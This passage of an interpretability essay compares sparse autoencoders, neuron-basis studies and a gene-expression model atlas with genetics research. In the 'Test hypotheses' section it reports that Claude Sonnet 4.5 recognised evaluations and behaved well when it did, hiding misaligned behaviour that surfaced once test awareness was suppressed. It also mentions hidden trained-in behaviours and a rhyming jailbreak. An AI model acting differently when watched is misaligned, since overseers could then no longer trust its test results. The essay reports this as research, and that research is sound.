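Entries can also combine concepts that a person would keep apart, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents a brown dog by adding a direction for "brown" to a direction for "dog", where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with separate entries uses each at strength 1. A dictionary with a single "brown dog" entry of length 1 needs to use it at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but their penalties differ:

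$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Training therefore favours the combined entry if the dictionary has room for it, even though the model in this example has no combined unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first. The second autoencoder split an entry for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

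In a related problem called feature absorption, a general entry is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific entry is active instead. An entry for words that begin with L might be inactive for "lion" because the entry for lions already includes that information. Someone relying on the general entry's label would not expect the exception. Smith and colleagues report that the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, a newer design, seems to have reduced this problem substantially.

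Different dictionaries can all describe real patterns in the activations, just as maps can divide the same country by climate or by language. But a feature in one dictionary is not necessarily a unit that the model uses, and a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Heap and colleagues found that labels scored similarly for trained networks and networks with random weights. A dictionary's labels may therefore describe the text accurately without revealing anything the network learned.

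The usual way of averaging label scores can be misleading too, as Smith and colleagues point out. Researchers typically score a random sample of entries and give each the same weight, although some entries are active far more often than others. A fairer average weights each entry's score $q_i$ by how often the entry is active, $p_i$:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, q_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose 99 entries score 0.9 but are each active on only 1 word in 10,000, while one entry scores 0.1 and is active on half of all words. The simple average is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each entry is active is 0.12. Most entries in this dictionary have good labels, but someone who looked up the active entries for an ordinary sentence would mostly see the bad one.

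### Back to neurons

Researchers would not need to train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, if neurons were easier to understand than they had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition.

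Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Cammarata had studied it years earlier and found almost no neurons in its last layer that made sense. After a few ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that flaws in the original design, made worse by weak tools, had made the neurons hard to understand. The network had not needed to pack unrelated concepts together for lack of space. In versions with fewer neurons, the neurons represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car.

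Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions may have started with one and extended it. Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final state might think its functions were unrelated.

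The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with the cutoff below which researchers ignore weak activations, and with what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one broad subject or several.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more formally. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

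That last test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responded only to Colorado, the description "American places" would still separate its passages from most random text. Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of labels for dictionary entries. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with activity simulated from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

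At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons do to the model rather than only at what activates them. Each neuron $j$ adds a fixed list of numbers $w_j$ to the model's activations, multiplied by its own activity $a_j$:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = a_j(x)\, w_j$$

A neuron can therefore respond to varied text and still have a consistent effect. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

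Even if most neurons have one job, a researcher may have to read a great many of them. The group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each model, they measured how many neurons they had to keep at each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model, by number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
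|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed still grew about 20-fold. The largest Gemma model has 62 layers, so it needed an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, although those dictionaries covered only one layer and reconstructed its activations imperfectly.

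The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested may also have given unusually good results. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting. They have not yet checked whether this is true of the Qwen model.

Neurons have a clear advantage over dictionary entries because they are parts of the model itself, so two researchers who study the same model will have the same list. But neurons and dictionary entries seem to have similar practical strengths and weaknesses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons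 also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given to a model. Peng and colleagues described roughly this pattern for dictionaries. However, amplifying chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so neurons can also be useful for acting on a known concept.

### An atlas of two gene-expression models

Researchers rarely know which concepts a language model should contain, but they can compare the features of a model trained on biology with decades of laboratory results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for two models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on the gene activity of at least 30 million individual cells. Both models process a cell somewhat as a language model processes a sentence, with genes in place of words.

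Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and catalogued 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they shared a known role more often than chance would predict. Suppose that 400 of 20,000 genes are involved in cell division. A random set of 20 genes would contain 0.4 of them on average, so a feature with eight of them among its top 20 would clearly be related to cell division. In Geneformer, 52% of features matched at least one entry in five biological databases, compared with 31% in scGPT.

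The size of the atlas is weak evidence of how many concepts the models contain, because larger dictionaries would probably have produced a larger atlas. Kendiukhov gave each Geneformer dictionary 4,608 entries, four times the number of activations in a layer. That makes 82,944 entries across 18 layers, and the atlas includes all but the 419 that were inactive on a test sample.

Kendiukhov also reports that a standard method for finding the main axes of variation misses 99.8% of the Geneformer features. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the study compared each layer's entries with only 50 axes and counted a match only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. If the entries were exactly perpendicular to one another, at most two could be that close to any one axis, so at most 100 of a layer's 4,608 entries, or about 2%, could match.

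Intervening on features gives better evidence that their labels mean something. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-labelled features from Geneformer, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median feature, predictions about genes that fitted its label changed 2.36 times as much as predictions about other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so the test found no specific effect, but it may have missed one because it used placeholder values instead of real gene activity.

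A feature can group the right genes together without representing how they affect one another. Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, or because something else controls both. To tell these cases apart, Kendiukhov used experiments in which researchers had reduced the activity of single genes in K562 cells, the leukaemia cells that Ota and colleagues also used. The study focused on 48 **transcription factors**, proteins that control how actively a cell uses other genes.

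For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells with reduced activity of the factor's gene through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation differed from that in normal cells. If the model had learned what the factor controls, the features that changed should involve the factor's known targets. Kendiukhov counted a factor as a success if the top genes of the responding features included more of those targets than expected by chance.

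The experiments clearly affected Geneformer, since 92 of a wider set of 100 genes caused at least one feature to change. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or about 6%, passed the test for known targets, far below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, an average of 2.4 would pass even if the model had learned nothing about regulation.

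Kendiukhov had trained the dictionary on only one kind of cell, which might have limited the number of successes. A new dictionary trained on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells raised the number from three to five, but none of the original three passed again. Kendiukhov takes this small and inconsistent improvement to mean that the limitation lies in Geneformer.

That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The second dictionary had the same size and design as the first, and it kept only the 32 strongest entries at each position, the kind of design that Paulo and Belrose found less stable. The two sets of successes could therefore disagree because the dictionaries differ, as well as because the model lacks regulatory information. A probe trained directly on Geneformer's activations might find regulatory information that both dictionaries lost, as the ordinary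 probe did for harmful requests.

The test may also have been too hard to pass. On average, only 2.54 features responded when researchers turned down a gene. With 20 top genes each, these features cover about 50 genes at most, so they could easily miss a factor's real targets. The database of known targets is also incomplete, and some of its entries may not apply to K562 cells. Kendiukhov could check whether the test is too hard by running it on the cells' measured gene activity, without Geneformer. If the known targets of most factors hardly change in 20 cells, even a perfect model of gene regulation would fail. Kendiukhov ran the test only on Geneformer, so it is not known whether scGPT would do better.

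## Where genes, synapses and model features are alike and where they differ

Interpretability researchers have compared their subject with biology for years. Chris Olah collected several comparisons in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which Olah called rough and speculative. In one, neurons correspond to genes, because a gene can have several unrelated effects and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In another, features correspond to genes, because they compete during training much as versions of a gene compete in a population. In a third, the whole model corresponds to a network of genes that switch one another on and off. These comparisons pair genes with different parts of a model, so anyone who borrows a lesson from genetics has to check whether the reason it held for genes also holds for the part of the model in question.

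The table compares the three fields on six points that affect which lessons carry over.

| | Genetic variants | Neurons and synapses | Features of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the list of units | nature | nature, though researchers define the cell types | the method, unless researchers study the model's own neurons |
| Role of chance | decides which of a parent's two copies a child inherits | affects development, but in no simple way | none, because the text determines which features are active |
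| Cost of interventions | high, and rarely possible in people | high, and practical only in some animals | low |
| Size of effects | mostly tiny for common diseases, occasionally large | varied | varied, and large in some cases |
| Independent sample | another person | another animal | another prompt, dictionary, training run or model, depending on the claim |
| Success | a prediction, a drug or a mechanism | a prediction or explanation of behaviour | a useful detector, a controlled behaviour or an explanation |

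### Where the list of units comes from

Each position in the genome holds one of four letters, so two laboratories that sequence the same person should get the same list. *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* argues that geneticists were lucky because, although almost any part of the genome might matter, the number of parts was fixed, so researchers could measure all of them once that became affordable. The fixed list also let Yengo and colleagues estimate how close they were to finding every region where common variants affect height.

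Neurons and synapses likewise exist whether or not anyone maps them, although neuroscientists have to decide which neurons belong to the same type. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?* (2024) tested the method on simulated data with known underlying variables and found that it could recover them. But when a network stores several variables in the same dimensions, nobody can identify them without already knowing what they are. Researchers do not know the true variables in a language model, so they cannot check the features on the list in the same way.

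Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They cite an experiment on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively on its own. The researchers could still read details of the task from the combined activity of the remaining neurons, so a catalogue of selective neurons would have missed that information.

GWAS is a weaker precedent for cataloguing features because features, unlike common variants, don't come as a fixed list. A geneticist can say that a scan covered 95% of common variants, but "95% of the features" has no clear meaning as long as different dictionaries divide the same activations differently. Researchers who go back to studying neurons have a fixed list again, but neurons may not be the right units. Jonas and Kording also found that a complete list of transistors was easy to misinterpret.

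### What chance does for geneticists

Each sibling inherits a random selection of the parents' variants, so comparing siblings works much like a randomised trial. The direction of cause is also clear, because illness does not change the DNA a person was born with.

Nothing similar happens in a language model. The text of a prompt determines which features are active and also what the model answers, so a feature can go with an answer without helping to produce it. Suppose that features A and B have equal strength in every prompt a researcher tries, and that the score for some answer is always twice that strength. Three rules fit the data perfectly:

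$$\text{score} = 2A, \qquad \text{score} = 2B, \qquad \text{score} = 5A - 3B$$

Removing B would leave the score unchanged under the first rule, reduce it to zero under the second and raise it under the third. More prompts of the same kind could never show which rule is right. Geneticists have this problem with neighbouring variants that people almost always inherit together.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a general version of this result. Removing or amplifying a feature usually moves the activations in directions that ordinary prompts do not. When it does, statistics based only on activations and outputs cannot determine even whether the intervention will raise or lower the output, under fairly broad assumptions.

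In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A statistical method selected and ranked 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it is only an illustration.

The wider comparison is better evidence. The team estimated the effect of each intervention from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation:

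$$\text{estimated effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output. Across four model-dictionary pairs, this estimate had the right sign for 91 to 97% of the removals that had any effect. Predictions from probes had the right sign for only 17 to 35%. The probes probably did worse than chance because they read only the end of the prompt, and so predicted no change for features that were active only earlier.

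An association found inside a model is weaker evidence of a cause than one found in a well-conducted genome-wide association study (GWAS). Researchers who use associations to choose which features to amplify or remove may choose the wrong ones.

### The cost of interventions

Geneticists needed very large association studies partly because they could not edit people's genomes to see who became ill. A researcher with access to a model's weights can remove a feature, rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged, and compare the outputs. Olah lists access to all the weights as one of interpretability's advantages over neuroscience.

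Interpretability researchers can also build controls that biologists cannot. Besides a network with entirely random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising one block, applying a random rotation to the activations, or using a copy of the network saved partway through training. Each control tests a different explanation for a result. For instance, if a sentiment probe works equally well after researchers randomise one block, its success is not evidence of what that block learned.

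Interpretability researchers can often test a proposed cause as soon as they think of it, whereas candidate-gene researchers argued for years over associations that nobody could test directly in people. Of the six differences, this one gives interpretability researchers the best reason to proceed differently than geneticists did.

Researchers still cannot test every possible intervention. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, describes a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. There are about a million ways to silence some subset of 20 neurons, and about $10^{90}$ for 300. The article also warns that an intervention can wrongly tie a function to one part of a network.

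Such errors are likely when a model has several routes to the same behaviour, each sufficient by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which many explanations fit the same observations. Stricter limits on which explanations are acceptable can reduce underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. The ease of running interventions is therefore a reason to test early and in several ways rather than rely on one successful test.

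### How widely the effects are spread

Geneticists badly underestimated how many genes they were looking for. According to *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, expected "about twelve genes" for diabetes. Natural selection tends to keep very harmful variants rare, which helps explain why the common variants had such small effects.

Training strengthens whatever reduces the model's errors and does not work against strong components in this way, so a few components could be responsible for most of a behaviour. The evidence so far is mixed. Meng and colleagues could replace a fact by editing one layer, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact. Hendrycks and Hiscott, two critics of the field, also note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers,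 2025) that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

A large intervention can also mislead people about what a component normally does. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment pushed a feature far beyond its usual range, much as a drug can change a gene's activity more than any common variant does. Such interventions show what people can achieve by acting on a component, but the component may normally contribute little.

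If a few components have large effects, researchers can find them with small, targeted tests, and the failures of candidate-gene research are less relevant. Those tests will miss most of the causes when many components each have a small effect. For most important behaviours of language models, nobody yet knows which case applies.

### A million features and one model

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of a million features and tests each one for association with whether a prompt is labelled happy or sad. Even if none of the features is related to mood, a 5% significance threshold will select about 50,000 of them by chance, as it would with a million genetic variants unrelated to a trait.

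Some of the 50,000 would probably have labels that seemed to fit, so someone reading the labels could not reliably remove the false results.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compares this problem directly with genomics and applies a remedy from statistics. Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small open model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and generated an artificial copy, called a knockoff, of each of the 512 most active features. The knockoffs imitated the correlations among the real features but contained no extra information about whether a review was positive.

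A classifier then used the features and copies together, and each feature competed with its copy to see which the classifier relied on more. A useless feature is as likely to lose as to win, so the number of clear losers gives an estimate of how many winners were merely lucky. The method chooses a winning margin $\tau$ that satisfies:

$$\frac{1 + \text{features that lose by at least } \tau}{\text{features that win by at least } \tau} \le 0.1$$

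Enkhbayar kept 129 features, so at most 11 lost by the same margin. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 10% of such discoveries should be false on average.

One of those assumptions is doubtful, because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, while many real features are zero most of the time and none are negative. Enkhbayar also concludes that the three quarters of features the test rejected are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because its effect is small or because another feature carries the same information.

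Researchers could also adopt the much stricter threshold that geneticists use. Take a feature whose correlation with mood is 0.1, so that it explains 1% of the variation. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is approximately:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 800 \quad \text{at 5\%}, \qquad n \approx \frac{(5.45 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 4{,}000 \quad \text{at 0.000005\%}$$

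Geneticists spent years recruiting enough people to meet the stricter threshold, but an interpretability researcher may need only a few thousand more prompts.

The additional prompts protect against chance but not against a biased sample. If the happy prompts are longer than the sad ones, features that respond to length will also pass the test, and collecting more prompts from the same source will make them look more significant. Differences in ancestry create the same problem in a GWAS.

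More prompts also cannot show that a result holds for another dictionary, another random seed or another model. Suppose researchers want to estimate an effect that varies between models, between dictionaries trained on the same model, and between prompts. With $M$ models, $D$ dictionaries per model and $n$ new prompts per dictionary, the variance of their average estimate is:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{dictionary}}^2}{MD} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{MDn}$$

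As an invented example, if the three standard deviations are 0.3, 0.2 and 1, the standard error with one model, one dictionary and 4,000 prompts is 0.36. Increasing the number of prompts to 4 million leaves it at 0.36. Splitting the original 4,000 prompts among ten models, with one dictionary each, reduces it to about 0.12.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same component in another model. A geneticist can look up the same variant in another person, but the tenth neuron in one model has no particular relation to the tenth neuron in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing components by their function, their position, when they develop, how they interact with other components, or their geometry.

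Trott tried two of these comparisons on 36 small models, with nine training runs from different seeds at each of four sizes. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all the models, at about the same stage, but their positions varied considerably more. Someone who had studied only one model could have predicted when the heads would appear in another much better than where they would appear.

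Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders learn different individual features, but that the features as a group cover much the same part of the activation space. For example, two autoencoders could represent the same plane with different pairs of directions. A claim about the plane would then replicate even though a claim about either direction would not.

Interpretability researchers can use millions of prompts, but this gives them less of an advantage in sample size than it seems to. Prompts may be the right sample for a claim about one model, but a claim about language models in general needs several models, and a study of one model is a single case however many prompts it uses.

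### What counts as success

Geneticists can predict a trait well without understanding it. *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* describes an imaginary Martian anthropologist who can predict which people are wealthy from their jobs and education, but doesn't realise that being wealthy means having a lot of money. Similarly, a genetic score for height can be useful even if geneticists don't understand how the genes affect height.

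Interpretability researchers disagree about whether prediction and control are enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately these could reconstruct a model's activations from a few active dictionary entries. They think they would have learned much faster from proxy tasks.

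People who use a model to learn about biology need its explanations to be correct as well. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) found that different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction by a genomic model. Most researchers in that field use only one method and report only the cases where it worked. The paper calls for standards like those for clinical trials, including systematic reports of failures.

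Interpretability researchers can measure success faster than geneticists. A company may wait years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but a researcher can test a new detector on a model immediately. Interpretability researchers are at a disadvantage, though, because safety often depends on rare cases. A genetic score for height is useful if it is accurate on average, even if it is badly wrong for a few people. Average accuracy would not be enough for an auditor looking for a behaviour that occurs in only a few conversations out of a million.

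### Catalogue first

These differences leave room for at least four readings of the older histories. One is that researchers should stop guessing and measure everything, because geneticists guessed badly about which genes affect depression and schizophrenia, and genome-wide scans for height found regions that nobody had reason to pick.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar ambition in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), but compares interpretability with medical scanning instead of genetics. He hopes for a "brain scan" likely to detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. The best argument for such a scan is that the most dangerous tendency might be one nobody has thought to test for.

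A reader of Nanda and colleagues' post defended open-ended research more broadly, arguing that curiosity often drives important scientific contributions and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them.

A feature catalogue lacks the properties that made GWAS reliable. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3% of a billion. The true share may be lower, because most entries in the largest dictionary were never active. The billion is also a guess, since there is no fixed list of concepts to count. An auditor who finds nothing alarming in such a catalogue can't tell how much of the model is still unsearched.

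Better dictionaries, or a successful return to studying neurons, might reduce this problem. For now, the cases are stronger evidence for using catalogues to find leads than for using them to rule out dangers.

### Test hypotheses

Targeted searches may have failed in genetics for reasons that often don't apply to language models. Candidate-gene researchers had small samples, were looking for tiny effects, and couldn't intervene on people's genes. Interpretability researchers can generate thousands of prompts, sometimes find large effects, and can intervene on a model immediately. This is an inference from the cases, but Nanda and colleagues' approach fits it well.

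Nanda and colleagues' main example concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team did not need a complete catalogue of features, because the suspiciously good result had given them something specific to look for. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

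Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, likens using mechanistic interpretability for AI safety to curing diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. This approach is very powerful when it works, but some diseases still lack good treatments. The alternative is to try treatments and learn from the ones that help, as people did with inoculation long before anyone knew about germs.

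The comparison is helpful but leaves out the option of understanding only some of the parts. The researchers who linked *PCSK9* to cholesterol did not have to understand every gene. Trying treatments also works only if doctors can tell whether patients have recovered, and the equivalent can be hard to tell for a model. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have no misaligned behaviour left by Anthropic's usual tests, and the researchers had to change its activations to reveal some.

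The weakness of this approach is that researchers can test only for problems they already suspect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows exploratory projects if researchers eventually check their ideas on a proxy task. But *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable reply, objects that the programme does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking their real goal. Depression researchers faced a similar danger when they treated each new significant association as progress towards understanding the illness. The cases suggest that researchers can partly address this problem by choosing tests on which the main rival explanations predict different results.

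### Survey first, then intervene

Combining the two kinds of search produced some of the best results in genetics and neuroscience, including the discovery of *PCSK9*, Chalfie's work on the worm's response to touch, and Ota and colleagues' model of haemoglobin.

Interpretability researchers can do the same with far fewer resources. Removing a million features one at a time on each of 4,000 prompts would take 4 billion runs of the model. But researchers can use gradients to estimate the effects of all the features on a prompt in a single backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. They could therefore survey every feature with 4,000 such passes, then remove the thousand most promising ones to check the estimates. Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by their gradient estimates had larger average effects on new prompts than sets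 chosen by correlations or probes.

A survey can't make up for a poor choice of units. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they may not accurately predict the effect of removing a feature completely. Even when the prediction is correct, researchers may not know what the feature does.

Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows how further interventions can help. Before a mouse moves, neural activity in both halves of its brain predicts the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The two results together suggest, as neither would alone, that either half can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

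For this reason, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers keep revisiting their choice of units as evidence comes in. For example, if a pattern stays the same across random seeds while its components change, the pattern may be the better unit of explanation. This is a good answer to the worry about units, but it slows the work, and researchers must still judge when an explanation is good enough.

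### Expect no short explanation

If the omnigenic model is right, geneticists could find every cause of a trait and still have no short explanation of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect something similar for AI. They argue that advanced models are complex systems, like the weather, with countless weak interactions among their parts.

Their best argument is that an advanced model is probably too large for a short explanation to capture everything it can do. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily grasp might fill a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If so short an explanation were complete, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short summary would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

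Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Meteorologists similarly predict the weather without following each molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that top-down methods have already helped to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

The argument about size is convincing for a complete explanation of a model, but it has little bearing on explanations of single behaviours. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of data at two bits per letter, yet "common variants influence red hair mostly through one gene" is a short, accurate explanation that is useful even though it does not explain height.

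Top-down methods can also miss unusual cases. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay, compares the usual practice of dissecting models to biology and recommends adding a physicist's search for simple, general principles. A reader objected that a single rhyming sentence can sometimes get past a model's safety training, and that an explanation that averages over millions of weights would not reveal this. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal, because a summary of many neurons also leaves out detail.

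To measure how far this pessimism is justified for a particular behaviour, researchers could rank the components by their effects, remove them in larger and larger groups, and see how many they must remove before the behaviour stops. They would also need to remove random groups of the same size for comparison, because removing enough components will disrupt almost any behaviour. A short explanation may be possible if ten components account for most of the behaviour, but if it takes a hundred thousand, researchers may have to settle for predicting the behaviour without explaining it, as a genetic score does for a trait.
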